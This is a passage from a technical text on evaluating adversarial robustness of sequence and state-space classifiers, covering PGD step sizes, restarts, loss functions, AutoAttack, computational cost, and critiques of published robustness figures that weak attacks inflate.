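Even with an exact gradient, PGD can miss an error if its steps are too short, its starting point is unlucky, or its loss leads it in the wrong direction. Image researchers have settled on fairly standard values for these settings. Researchers who study sequence models choose them less consistently, and some choices prevent the attack from reaching most of the perturbation set.

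### The attack on a batch of padded sequences

The pseudocode below attacks B sequences at once, each padded to T time steps with d numbers per step. The cap on each change is ε.

```
inputs: model f, sequences X [B, T, d], true lengths n [B], labels y [B],
        budget eps, step size alpha, attack steps K, runs R,
        valid range [a, b]

M    = 1 at real time steps, 0 at padding
low  = max(-eps, a - X)
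high = min(+eps, b - X)
error_found[i] = false for every sequence i

for run = 1 to R:
    if run == 1:  delta = 0
    else:         delta = uniform random values between -eps and +eps
    delta = M * clip(delta, low, high)

    for k = 0 to K:
        reset the hidden state
        logits = f(X + delta, n)
        for each i with argmax(logits[i]) != y[i]:
            error_found[i] = true; save delta[i]
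        if k == K or error_found is true for all i:
            end this run
        total = sum of loss(logits[i], y[i]) over all i without an error
        g     = gradient of total with respect to delta
        delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
        delta = M * clip(delta, low, high)

attack-based robust accuracy = share of i with error_found[i] = false
```

The first run starts from the clean input, so its check at k = 0 also identifies the sequences the model gets wrong without any attack. Every later run is a random restart.

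The model needs the true lengths n because a recurrent classifier should use its state at the last real time step. If it uses the state after the padding, the attack targets a slightly different model from the deployed one, unless the deployed software also uses that state. The code sums the losses instead of averaging them because averaging would divide every gradient by B and bring the smallest ones closer to rounding to zero.

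The check at every attack step saves time and also catches errors that later steps undo. Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and another class 0.60, which is an error with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. One step later the probabilities are 0.35 for the correct class and 0.33 and 0.32 for the others. The loss has risen to 1.05, but the label is correct again, so an attack that checked only its final δ would miss the error. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, doesn't check for errors during the run.

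### How far the attack can travel

One attack step moves a value by at most α, and clipping can only shorten the move. After K steps, no value is more than K·α from where it started. The farthest that any value might need to go is from one edge of its interval to the other, a distance of 2ε. An attack that should be able to reach every permitted change from every starting point therefore needs

K · α ≥ 2ε

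From the clean input, K·α ≥ ε is enough. Both conditions are minimums, because when a value's gradient changes sign, some steps undo earlier ones.

In the three-step model, with input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and ε = 0.15, the label flips once all three values have fallen by about 0.114. With α = 0.01 and a clean start, the attack lowers each value by 0.01 per step. After 7 steps h_3 is still 0.077, and an evaluation that stopped there would count the input as robust. After 11 steps h_3 is 0.007. At step 12 it falls to −0.010 and the label flips. If all three changes happen to start at +0.15, the attack needs 27 steps. With α = 0.04 and a clean start, it needs 3 steps.

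*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) used much shorter steps. The budget was 0.1 and the step size was 0.0005, and attacks started from a random change of at most 0.001 per value. An attack therefore needs 200 steps to get from the clean input to the edge of the perturbation set. Han ran the attacks for 1,000 "epochs". If each epoch is one attack step, the attack could travel 0.5, or five times the budget, which is plenty. An attack with α = ε/4 travels the same distance in 20 steps.

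The adversarial training in the same study is more doubtful. It used 40 steps of PGD, but Han gives no separate step size for it. If the steps were 0.0005, they could move a value by only 0.02 in total, or to 0.021 from the clean reading if the random start moved it in the same direction. The model would then have trained against about a fifth of the budget used in the tests. This affects the study's main comparison, in which an ensemble of models trained with data augmentation kept 55.9% accuracy under PGD and the adversarially trained model kept 53.8%. A step size of 0.005 would have let the same 40 steps cross the whole set of allowed perturbations with no extra computation.

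Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effect of short steps using tables of network-traffic features rather than sequences. They attacked a small neural network with ten steps at budgets up to 0.30 and averaged its accuracy over the budgets.

| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One full-size step | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.761 |
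| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.674 |

With α up to 0.02, ten steps did less damage than one. The travel rule explains this, since ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the effect to clipping instead, and treat 10 · 0.01 as if it equalled 0.30. They also call it specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to any input. Their advice to set α = ε/K for each budget removes most of the problem, but a single change in the gradient's sign is still enough to keep a value from reaching the edge of the budget.

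A common setting avoids these problems. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of images, used α = ε/4, 20 steps and three random restarts, and counted the worst result for each image. Eight steps of ε/4 are enough to cross the set, so 20 leave ample room for changes of direction. Another option is to tune the attack, as Wang and colleagues did in their work on misleading explanations of time-series classifiers. They tried 100, 200 and 300 steps with step sizes from 0.001 to 1.0 and chose the best combination on a validation set. Tuning takes more computation, and an evaluation that tries several settings on the test inputs should count every error that any of them finds.

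The travel rule also applies to L2 budgets, where α is the length of the whole step. If the budget for a sequence is r√(T·d), it grows with the sequence's length, and the step size has to grow in proportion. A fixed α that is large enough to cross the allowed set for short recordings may be too small for long ones.

### Starting points and restarts

PGD follows the loss gradient uphill from its starting point, and the first direction isn't always a good one. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, describe an input whose loss rises fastest towards one wrong class, although only a different wrong class lies within the perturbation budget. An attack that starts from the clean input moves towards the class it can't reach. A random start may send it in a different direction, but they note that this helps only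 if the attack runs several times.

Restarts are an inefficient way to make up for steps that are too short. In the three-step model with ε = 0.15, only about 1% of the perturbation set is harmful, so random starts alone rarely find an error. Seven steps of 0.01 from a random start find one about 17% of the time. Ten such runs have about an 85% chance of finding at least one error and take up to 70 steps, whereas a single run of 27 steps always finds one.

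Restarts can help a lot, however, when the gradient has vanished. In the model with a recurrent weight of 3 and a sequence of 50 time steps, gradient steps can't move the first input, which decides the label. A uniformly random start flips the label about one time in six, so 20 restarts have about a 97% chance of finding the error. The starting distribution must be wide, because with starting changes of at most 0.001, as in Han's settings, every run would begin in almost the same place and none would succeed.

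Sriramanan and colleagues start at a random corner of the set, with every value changed by exactly +ε or −ε. They argue that the gradient is more reliable further from the clean input. This raises the chance of a successful start from about one in six to three in eight in the model with a weight of 3, and from about 1% to one in eight in the three-step model, where one of the eight corners is harmful. These gains depend partly on how few inputs matter. If an error required the right sign at each of 100 time steps, a random corner would almost never produce it. A corner start also makes the travel rule stricter, since any value that starts on the wrong side has to move the full 2ε.

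With an L2 budget, a random start perturbs the input in a random direction by a random length up to ε. The attack should apply the padding mask before it sets the length, or part of the perturbation will fall on time steps that the attacker can't change.

### Why more steps can stop helping

Once an attack has enough steps to reach the perturbation limit ε, extra steps often add nothing. In the three-step model with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, every value of δ reaches −0.1 at the third step and stays there, so the remaining 997 steps of a 1,000-step attack would change nothing.

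The attack can also oscillate around an error without finding it. Suppose the loss for a single value peaks at δ = 0.065, and the model errs only when δ is between 0.055 and 0.07. With α = 0.04 and a start at 0, δ goes to 0.04, then to 0.08, where the gradient points back, then to 0.04 again. It keeps alternating between these two points and never lands in the range where the model errs. Halving the step size solves the problem, because a step of 0.02 from either point lands on 0.06. Starting at 0.02 with the original step size also works, because the first step lands on 0.06.

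Doldo and colleagues found in March 2025 that such cycles are common when sign-step PGD with a fixed α attacks robust image models. The next δ depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier δ will repeat the same steps indefinitely. If no δ in the cycle caused an error, the attack can stop without changing its result. Their method stores a short numerical fingerprint of each δ and ends the run when a fingerprint recurs.

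They tested this on 12 adversarially robust models for ImageNet, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with α = ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. Accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection, and the method saved up to 96% of the steps. For one large ImageNet model, the total fell from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million. Both versions stopped once the model misclassified the image, so nearly all the savings came from images on which the attack failed. On two CIFAR100 models, the method saved less than 2% of the steps, because the attack seldom repeated a point within 1,000 steps. On one CIFAR10 image, the cycle began only after 845 steps.

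Most successful attacks were very short, with a median of 3 steps for eleven of the models and 2 for the other. A few images took far longer. For one CIFAR100 model the median was 2 but the mean was almost 8, and Doldo and colleagues report that some images need thousands of steps. The low median doesn't justify setting K = 3, because it reflects the images that were easy to break and the choice of K matters most for the hard ones.

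All of these figures are for images. Stopping at a repeated δ is justified for any sequence classifier as long as the step size is fixed and the model and its gradient are deterministic. Dropout, a hidden state carried over from the previous run or slight differences between runs on a graphics processor can all break the repetition. Momentum does too, because the next δ then also depends on earlier steps. With α = ε/4 and a clean start, each number in δ can take only nine values, so δ must eventually repeat. But a sequence of 100 numbers has 9¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the image results don't show how soon a repeat would occur with a recurrent network.

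There is some evidence that taking more steps can weaken an attack on a sequence model. Baronov and colleagues compared one full-size step with ten shorter ones, which started from the clean series and had a step size between ε/10 and ε. On an LSTM that classifies household power-consumption records, the single step changed 36.1% of predictions and the ten-step attack only 11.3%. Ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to reach the edge of the set, so the travel rule alone doesn't explain the result. A separate network, which they trained to generate perturbations and applied repeatedly, changed 67.4%. The ten-step attack therefore missed many possible errors, at least if all three attacks had the same budget (the study gives a range of 0.3 to 0.4). For the other eight combinations of dataset and model, ten steps changed more predictions than one. An evaluation can guard against the exception by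 adding a one-step attack, which takes little extra computation, and counting every error that either attack finds.

### Choosing the loss

PGD maximises a loss as a substitute for finding an error directly, and attackers use several losses. In the table, z_j is the logit for class j, t is a wrong class the attacker has chosen, and z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits.

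| Loss to maximise | Formula | Classes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 2 |
| Logit margin | max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y | 2 |
| Targeted margin | z_t − z_y | 2 |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)) | 3 |
| Targeted DLR | (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2) | 4 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted mixture of the directions towards all the wrong classes:

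∇L = Σ over j ≠ y of p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

With two classes the sum has one term, so cross-entropy and the two margin losses give gradients with the same signs. Sign-step PGD then takes the same path with all three, unless the model is so overconfident that p_j rounds to zero. For a fault detector that outputs only "fault" or "no fault", changing the loss therefore helps with numerical problems but little else.

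With more than two classes, moving toward one wrong class can mean moving away from another. Suppose that raising one reading increases z_A − z_y at a rate of 3 and lowers z_B − z_y at a rate of 1, where A and B are wrong classes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.1 · 3 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.1, so an attack using cross-entropy raises the reading. The logit margin depends only on the true class and B, the more likely wrong class, so an attack using the margin lowers the reading. Targeted attacks try both directions in separate runs, which takes more computation but doesn't depend on guessing in advance which wrong class to target.

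Croce and Hein compared the untargeted losses on 43 image models, using the same attack and the same number of steps. The average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the logit margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They designed DLR to stay the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so overconfidence can't shrink it.

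DLR can't be used on many sequence classifiers, because it needs a third logit and they have only two classes. The CERN collimator classifier has three classes, which is enough for DLR but not for its targeted form. The logit margin is the simplest replacement in both cases.

Even the logit margin can send the attack in the wrong direction. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the best wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attack can fail when these parts point in opposite directions and the less useful one is larger. In the paper's example, the input is a single number at 0 that may move by up to 2 either way. Near 0, increasing the input lowers the correct logit quickly, while decreasing it raises the wrong logit more slowly. The attack follows the steeper slope to +2, where the model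 still predicts the correct label, and misses the error at −2.

To address this, they begin some runs by raising only the wrong logit and others by lowering only the correct one, then switch to the full margin partway through. On 6 of 17 adversarially trained image models, this lowered accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best single attack they had tried before. Several of these models had such unbalanced gradients that raising the wrong logit alone worked better than the full margin. Raising it alone worked worse on an ordinary adversarially trained network, so it should supplement the standard loss, not replace it. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full confidence, as a major cause of the imbalance. A classifier with a single output number, such as the three-step model, has only one gradient to follow, so its loss can't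 be split this way.

Sriramanan and colleagues instead add to the margin a term that rewards any change in the model's probabilities from their values at the starting point. The term's weight falls steadily to zero, so the early steps explore more widely and the later ones maximise the true margin.

The update rule seems to matter less than the loss. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) attacked four robust CIFAR10 models using plain PGD, PGD with momentum, and Adam. Momentum carries part of the previous step into the next, while Adam adapts the step for each value. For each model, accuracy under the three update rules differed by no more than 0.7 percentage points.

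### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The best fixed step size differs between models. Croce and Hein found that α = ε/4 was usually a good choice and α = 2ε usually a bad one, but 2ε worked better against one defended CIFAR10 network, reducing its accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.8% for ε/4. They think the large step acts as a kind of informed random search, which works better when a defence has made the gradients unhelpful.

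Their Auto-PGD removes the choice. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the set at once, and halves it when progress slows. For 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints it halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

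After halving, the attack returns to the δ with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum, weighting the new step by 0.75 and the previous one by 0.25. In the example where δ alternated between 0.04 and 0.08, the halving rule would break the cycle. The user sets only K, and the checkpoints adjust to it, so a larger K gives a longer initial search with big steps as well as more small steps at the end.

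AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps.
2. **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** runs for 100 steps against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, by approximating the boundary between two classes as flat. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
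4. **Square Attack** tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and may query the model up to 5,000 times.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The combination is useful because the attacks have different weaknesses. On one CIFAR10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0%. On another model, whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, the gradient attacks left accuracy at 32% or higher, while Square Attack reduced it to 20%.

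AutoAttack needs some changes before it can test a sequence model. Its image setting restricts inputs to values between 0 and 1, but standardised sensor readings can fall outside that range. It doesn't handle padding, so the model needs a wrapper like the one in the CERN study. Targeted DLR and the nine target classes don't suit a classifier with few labels. Square patches make little sense in a one-channel signal, where the natural equivalent is a short run of consecutive time steps. Auto-PGD is easier to adapt to sequence models. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) included it among its attacks on 14 time-series architectures, including an LSTM and a GRU.

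Auto-PGD's advantage over plain PGD is less clear than its wide use suggests. Croce and Hein compared it with six fixed-step versions, three with momentum and three without. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average advantage was small, with model accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version.

Doldo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on seven CIFAR models. Plain PGD with α = ε/4 and up to 500 steps gave lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of them, by as much as 11 percentage points. But Croce and Hein had also tested one of those five and measured nearly the same accuracy under Auto-PGD (61.47%) and plain PGD (61.86%). Doldo and colleagues measured a similar 62.02% under plain PGD, but 69.35% under Auto-PGD. They don't explain why their Auto-PGD figure is nearly 8 points higher than Croce and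 Hein's. Something in their setup probably weakened Auto-PGD, which would make the other large differences in their comparison suspect too. On the three models where the two attacks came within 1.3 points of each other, Auto-PGD gave the lower accuracy twice and plain PGD once.

Doldo and colleagues' criticism of the original comparison is still partly valid. Croce and Hein gave plain PGD five runs of 100 steps, whereas an attack that restarts as soon as it enters a cycle could fit more runs into the same 500 steps. In Doldo and colleagues' test, however, such restarts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. The evidence supports running both attacks and combining their errors, at least until someone makes the same comparison on recurrent models.

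### Computational cost

With the pseudocode above, an input that survives every attack takes R·(K + 1) forward passes and R·K backward passes. Checking for errors adds only the one extra forward pass per run, because the other checks reuse the logits that the gradient needs anyway. In a recurrent model each pass goes through all T time steps, so the work for N such inputs is about

N · R · K · T state updates forward, and as many backward

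Doubling T, K or R doubles the work. For 1,000 sequences of 500 time steps, with K = 100 and R = 5, the total is 250 million state updates in each direction. Inputs that fail early take much less work if the code removes them from the batch. If 40% of the inputs fail in the first few steps of the first run, the work falls by almost 40%.

Restarts are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel if it has enough memory. Attack steps must run one after another, as must the time steps of an ordinary recurrent network. With K = 100 attack steps and T = 500 time steps, attacking even a single sequence takes 50,000 consecutive state updates, plus the backward passes. State-space models are faster on long inputs because their mostly linear update lets the hardware process many time steps in parallel.

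Memory grows with T and with the number of sequences in the batch, but not with K, because the attack can discard the stored states after every step. Switching off the gradients for the model's weights saves time, since the attack uses only the gradient for the input.

AutoAttack takes far more computation than a typical PGD run. On a model with at least ten classes, an input that survives all four attacks goes through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, each with one forward and one backward pass. It also goes through 900 steps of FAB, which take longer, and up to 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. For a sequence of 500 time steps, Square Attack alone can require 2.5 million state updates. Three runs of 20-step PGD need only 63 forward and 60 backward passes, so it makes sense to run them first and use AutoAttack only on the sequences that survive.

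Baronov and colleagues avoid the repeated backward passes by training a network to produce the perturbation in one forward pass. Once trained, the network is much faster than PGD, which makes it useful for generating many perturbed inputs. Its results were uneven, so it can only supplement PGD for measuring robustness. On a convolutional model for the power-consumption data, it changed 45.6% of predictions, while ten gradient steps changed 88.7%.

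## How a fixed number of attack steps inflates robust accuracy

Most evaluations count an input as robust if the attack stops after K steps without finding an error, which can greatly inflate robust accuracy. In one study of state-space models, accuracy stayed above 99% under ten steps of PGD, but AutoAttack found errors on nearly every image.

### Counting the inputs that survive

An input counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly both without any change and after every change that the attack tries. Write δ_{i,r,k} for the change to input i after step k of run r. Then

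attack-based robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[c(x_i) = y_i] · min over r, k of 1[c(x_i + δ_{i,r,k}) = y_i]

The minimum applies to each input separately, before the sum. This matters whenever there are several runs, as in this example with five inputs and three runs:

| Input | Clean | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| B | correct | wrong | correct | correct | no |
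| C | correct | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| D | correct | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| E | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | no |

The three runs leave accuracies of 80%, 60% and 80%, but only one input in five survived all three, so the right figure is 20%. Both the worst single run (60%) and the average (73%) are too high. The average measures how the classifier fares against an attacker who gets one random try.

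Robust accuracy is usually calculated over all test inputs, including those the model gets wrong without an attack, as in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Attack success rate is usually calculated over only the inputs the model gets right without an attack. With these denominators, robust accuracy under an attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 40% under that attack.

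### Why the count is an upper bound

The attack tries a finite number of changes, but the perturbation set usually contains infinitely many, so the attack can miss some that cause errors. The measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, provided that every change tried is permitted and preserves the true label, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

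Running the attack for more steps (a larger K) tries more changes to each input, so the number of inputs the model still gets right stays the same or falls, provided the code checks the model's output for errors at every step.

An attack on a forecasting model searches for a large error instead of a wrong label. The error it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error, whereas a classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. A weak PGD attack therefore makes both kinds of model look more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that attacks without access to the model can cause significant forecasting errors compared with PGD.

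The argument doesn't limit how far the bound can be from the true value. Lee and Chandrakasan illustrate the effect of K alone with two versions of an image network they trained on CIFAR10, one without regularisation and one with a penalty on large weights that grew stronger during training. They used an L2 budget of 0.5 and had already corrected the attack for vanishing losses and for kinks in the network.

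With 5 attack steps, accuracy was 0.12% for the first network and 7.11% for the second, so the penalty seemed to help a little. With 100 steps, the second network's accuracy was also below 0.1%, so the penalty had only made the errors slower to find. Lee and Chandrakasan warn that small step counts are typical where backward passes need a lot of computation, and a recurrent model with long inputs is such a case. Lee and Chandrakasan also tried starting the attack in a direction where the gradient changes quickly. This takes two extra backward passes, but it made the attack stronger for the same total number of passes.

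More steps of the same attack don't always lower robust accuracy as far as a stronger attack does. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a budget of 8/255. Fifty steps are plenty for most images, so much of the difference probably comes from the loss, the step sizes and the other attacks in AutoAttack.

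### Sampling error

The test inputs are only a sample, which adds a second kind of error. If the attack-based robust accuracy is a on N inputs, the 95% margin is about

± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/N)

For an accuracy of 40% on 1,000 inputs, the margin of error is ±3 percentage points. Samples of this size are common because strong attacks take a lot of computation. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation examples. For the CERN study's 79.4% on 296 windows, the margin is about ±4.6 points.

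Testing more inputs reduces sampling error, which can shift measured robust accuracy in either direction. It does not reduce the error from a weak attack, which only raises the figure, so a narrow margin of error is not evidence that the attack was strong.

Two models should face the same attack on the same inputs. Suppose both are tested on 1,000 inputs, and their robust accuracies are near 40% and differ by 3 points. If each model had its own random sample, the margin on the difference would be about ±4.3 points, and the gap could easily be chance. On shared inputs, the cases where both models survive or both fail cancel out. Only the disagreements matter:

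± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Here b is the number of inputs on which only the first model withstands the attack, and c is the number on which only the second does. If b = 70 and c = 40, the difference is still 3 points, but the margin is now about ±2 points.

The CERN result shows why b and c are worth publishing. When Fink and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on perturbed inputs, the number of surviving windows rose from 235 to 255. Those totals would be the same whether the new model gained 20 windows and lost none or gained 70 and lost 50. In the first case, the improvement is clear. In the second, the margin of error is ±7.2 points, wider than the 6.8-point improvement.

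None of these margins includes the variation from retraining. A model retrained from a different random seed will have a somewhat different robust accuracy, so a claim about an architecture or a training method should be based on runs with several seeds.

### State-space models that read digits pixel by pixel

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) report a large gap between two attacks on sequence models. They trained five models to read images as sequences. Three of them, S4, DSS and S5, update their state by a fixed linear rule. The other two are Mamba, whose rule depends on the current input, and Mega, which combines a fixed rule with attention so that it can compare all the time steps with one another.

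Each MNIST digit was a sequence of 784 time steps, with one pixel per time step. Training and testing both used PGD with 10 steps of α = 0.04 and a budget of ε = 0.3 per pixel. Ten PGD steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4. This is enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image, but crossing the whole perturbation set takes 0.6.

The table shows results for adversarial training with PGD and for TRADES, a variant that trains on clean inputs and penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed versions. All figures are percentages of test images.

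| Model | PGD training: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 53.26 | 99.92 | 0.26 | 99.29 | 99.11 | 89.01 |
| DSS | 59.87 | 99.95 | 0.62 | 99.21 | 98.97 | 89.46 |
| S5 | 96.95 | 99.92 | 0.65 | 98.95 | 98.17 | 81.15 |
| Mega | 42.13 | 99.95 | 0.79 | 99.24 | 99.05 | 11.09 |
| Mamba | 37.18 | 99.87 | 0.53 | 98.84 | 98.86 | 53.03 |

After PGD training, S4 classified 99.92% of the attacked images correctly but only 53.26% of the clean ones. The 99.92% can't be a robust accuracy, because the attacker is free to change nothing, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. S4 must have misclassified at least 46.66% of the images before the attack and classified them correctly after it.

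Counting the clean image as one of the attack's attempts would have fixed part of the problem without any extra attack steps. Robust accuracy would have dropped to between 53.18% and 53.26%, a narrow range because PGD caused errors on only 0.08% of the images. This check would have removed nearly half of the apparent robustness, and AutoAttack removes almost all of the rest.

Checking clean accuracy doesn't reliably reveal a problem. S5 had a clean accuracy of 96.95%, but its robust accuracy was below 1%.

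The TRADES results are less bizarre but perhaps more worrying, because the PGD-10 figures don't look wrong. Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 were both around 99% for every model. With 10,000 test images, the sampling margin on the PGD-10 figures is under 0.3 points. Someone who ran only PGD-10 would have concluded that the five architectures were equally robust, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 11.09% to 89.46%.

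Mega's 11.09% is also lower than the score of a model that learned nothing. All five models trained with a third method, YOPO, failed to converge and scored 11.35% on clean images, under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so these models presumably output "1" for every image, which no attack could change.

The models without adversarial training show a smaller version of the same effect. Under PGD-10, Mamba kept 25.53% accuracy, Mega 9.54%, and the other three between 3.66% and 7.34%. Under AutoAttack, all five fell below 0.3%, so the differences under PGD-10 reflect how well that attack works on each model. This counts against Qi and colleagues' suggestion that attention and input-dependent rules help somewhat against adversarial examples.

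### Overfitting to the attack, or reading the label from it

A model trained against PGD can do better on attacked images than on clean ones, which Qi and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that MNIST digits contain little semantic information, so the model may learn spurious features that work only against this attack. They say TRADES avoids this because it ties the outputs on perturbed images to those on clean ones.

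MNIST may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD on the same digits kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The state-space models themselves, or training with only ten fairly long steps, must also contribute.

More specifically, the perturbation may reveal the label. PGD uses the true label y to compute the gradient, so an attack on a 3 pushes the pixels in a different direction from an attack on an 8. A model trained only on attacked images can learn to recognise the perturbation and ignore the digit.

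A jagged loss makes this possible. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and a single adjustable input. Its score for the positive class falls at a rate of 1 as the input rises, except that it jumps up by 0.02 every 0.01. The gradient reflects only the falling stretches. If the true label is positive, the attack raises the input by 0.04 to lower the score. The score falls by 0.04 along the slopes but rises by 0.08 at the four jumps, for a net rise of 0.04. If the true label is negative, the attack lowers the input by 0.04 to raise the score, but the score falls by 0.04.

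Either way, each attack step makes the model more confident in the right answer. After enough steps to reach a cap of 0.3, the score has moved by 0.3 in the correct direction, so any input with a clean score between −0.3 and 0.3 gets the correct label, including those the model misclassifies without the attack. For inputs in this range, an attack that happened to start at the opposite edge, or a search that ignores gradients, would find an error immediately.

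The two explanations are compatible, since inferring the label from the perturbation is one way of overfitting to an attack. But the second better explains the low clean accuracy, which is the most peculiar result in the table. It is also easy to test by running the same PGD with a deliberately wrong label. If S4 infers the label from the perturbation, it should predict that wrong label. If it has merely learned features that fail on unfamiliar inputs, its predictions should be less consistent with the label used in the attack.

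Training on one-step attacks can produce a related failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a CIFAR10 network trained with the one-step method at a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because clean accuracy stayed high, checking it would not have revealed the failure.

### A ranking that depends on the attack

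On CIFAR10, none of the results are impossible, but the choice of attack changes which model wins. Each image became a sequence of 1,024 time steps with three colour values each. The budget was 0.031 and the step size 0.007, so ten steps could cross the whole perturbation set. These are the results after PGD training:

| Model | Clean | PGD-10, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | PGD-10, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
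|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega | 72.54 | 40.53 | 25.79 | 30.68 | 25.26 |
| DSS | 64.92 | 37.31 | 31.65 | 37.07 | 31.60 |
| S4 | 64.67 | 36.19 | 30.90 | 35.66 | 30.60 |
| Mamba | 58.69 | 35.98 | 33.07 | 35.07 | 32.28 |
| S5 | 53.93 | 31.49 | 28.89 | 31.13 | 28.69 |

At the best checkpoint, Mega ranks first of the five models under PGD-10 but last under AutoAttack, while Mamba moves from fourth to first. PGD-10 overstates robust accuracy by at least 14.7 points for Mega and at least 2.6 for S5. Because the inflation differs between models, PGD-10 is unreliable for comparing them.

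After TRADES training, Mega had the highest accuracy against both PGD-10 (43.65%) and AutoAttack (37.50%). It did not lead against both after PGD training, although the study reports that it did for adversarial training in general. The study also concludes that Mamba's input-dependent rule doesn't help with adversarial training, because Mamba scored lower than S4 and DSS. But after PGD training, Mamba scored higher than both against AutoAttack.

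Qi and colleagues support their view of Mamba with a theorem about how far a perturbation can shift a state-space model's output. For the models with fixed rules, the expected squared shift has an upper and a lower bound, and the lower bound grows with sequence length. For Mamba there may be no useful upper bound. But the lower bound is proportional to the square of the average perturbation, so it is zero if the positive and negative changes cancel. A large shift in the output also doesn't necessarily change the label. The theorem may well describe something real about these models, but it doesn't show which is the most robust classifier.

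Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy is a further problem. Qi and colleagues tested each model after every training epoch and defined the best checkpoint as the one with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. This favors checkpoints on which PGD-10 happened to work badly. For S4 without adversarial training, the best checkpoint scored 10.38% under PGD-10 and the last one 0.00%, with almost the same clean accuracy. A separate validation set would remove the bias from choosing on the test data, but the selection would still favor models on which the attack fails, so it also needs a stronger attack.

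Mega ranks first only because of this selection. Its best checkpoint came at epoch 39 of 180. By the last checkpoint, its PGD-10 accuracy had fallen by almost ten points, to 30.68%, and it ranked last under both attacks. Qi and colleagues treat this fall as clear evidence of robust overfitting, where a model keeps improving on perturbed training inputs and gets worse on perturbed test inputs. But AutoAttack accuracy fell by only half a point, from 25.79% to 25.26%, so PGD-10 accuracy fell mostly because PGD-10 had overstated Mega's robustness at the best checkpoint.

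Qi and colleagues' own remedy is another example. They added a small module to S4 and DSS that rescales the state-space layer's output, using one of three activation functions. For DSS with PGD training and the ReLU version of the module, accuracy rose from 37.31% to 40.68% under PGD-10 but fell from 31.65% to 28.48% under AutoAttack. In the other eleven combinations on CIFAR10 with PGD training or TRADES, accuracy rose under both attacks, so the module seems to help in general.

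### Seven short steps against a recurrent network

Older evaluations of recurrent networks often used even weaker attacks. In 2020, Erichson and colleagues tested their Lipschitz RNN, which combines a linear term with a tanh term in its update and uses weights designed to keep the state stable. They fed in each MNIST digit as 98 time steps of eight pixels and compared the network with two other recurrent designs.

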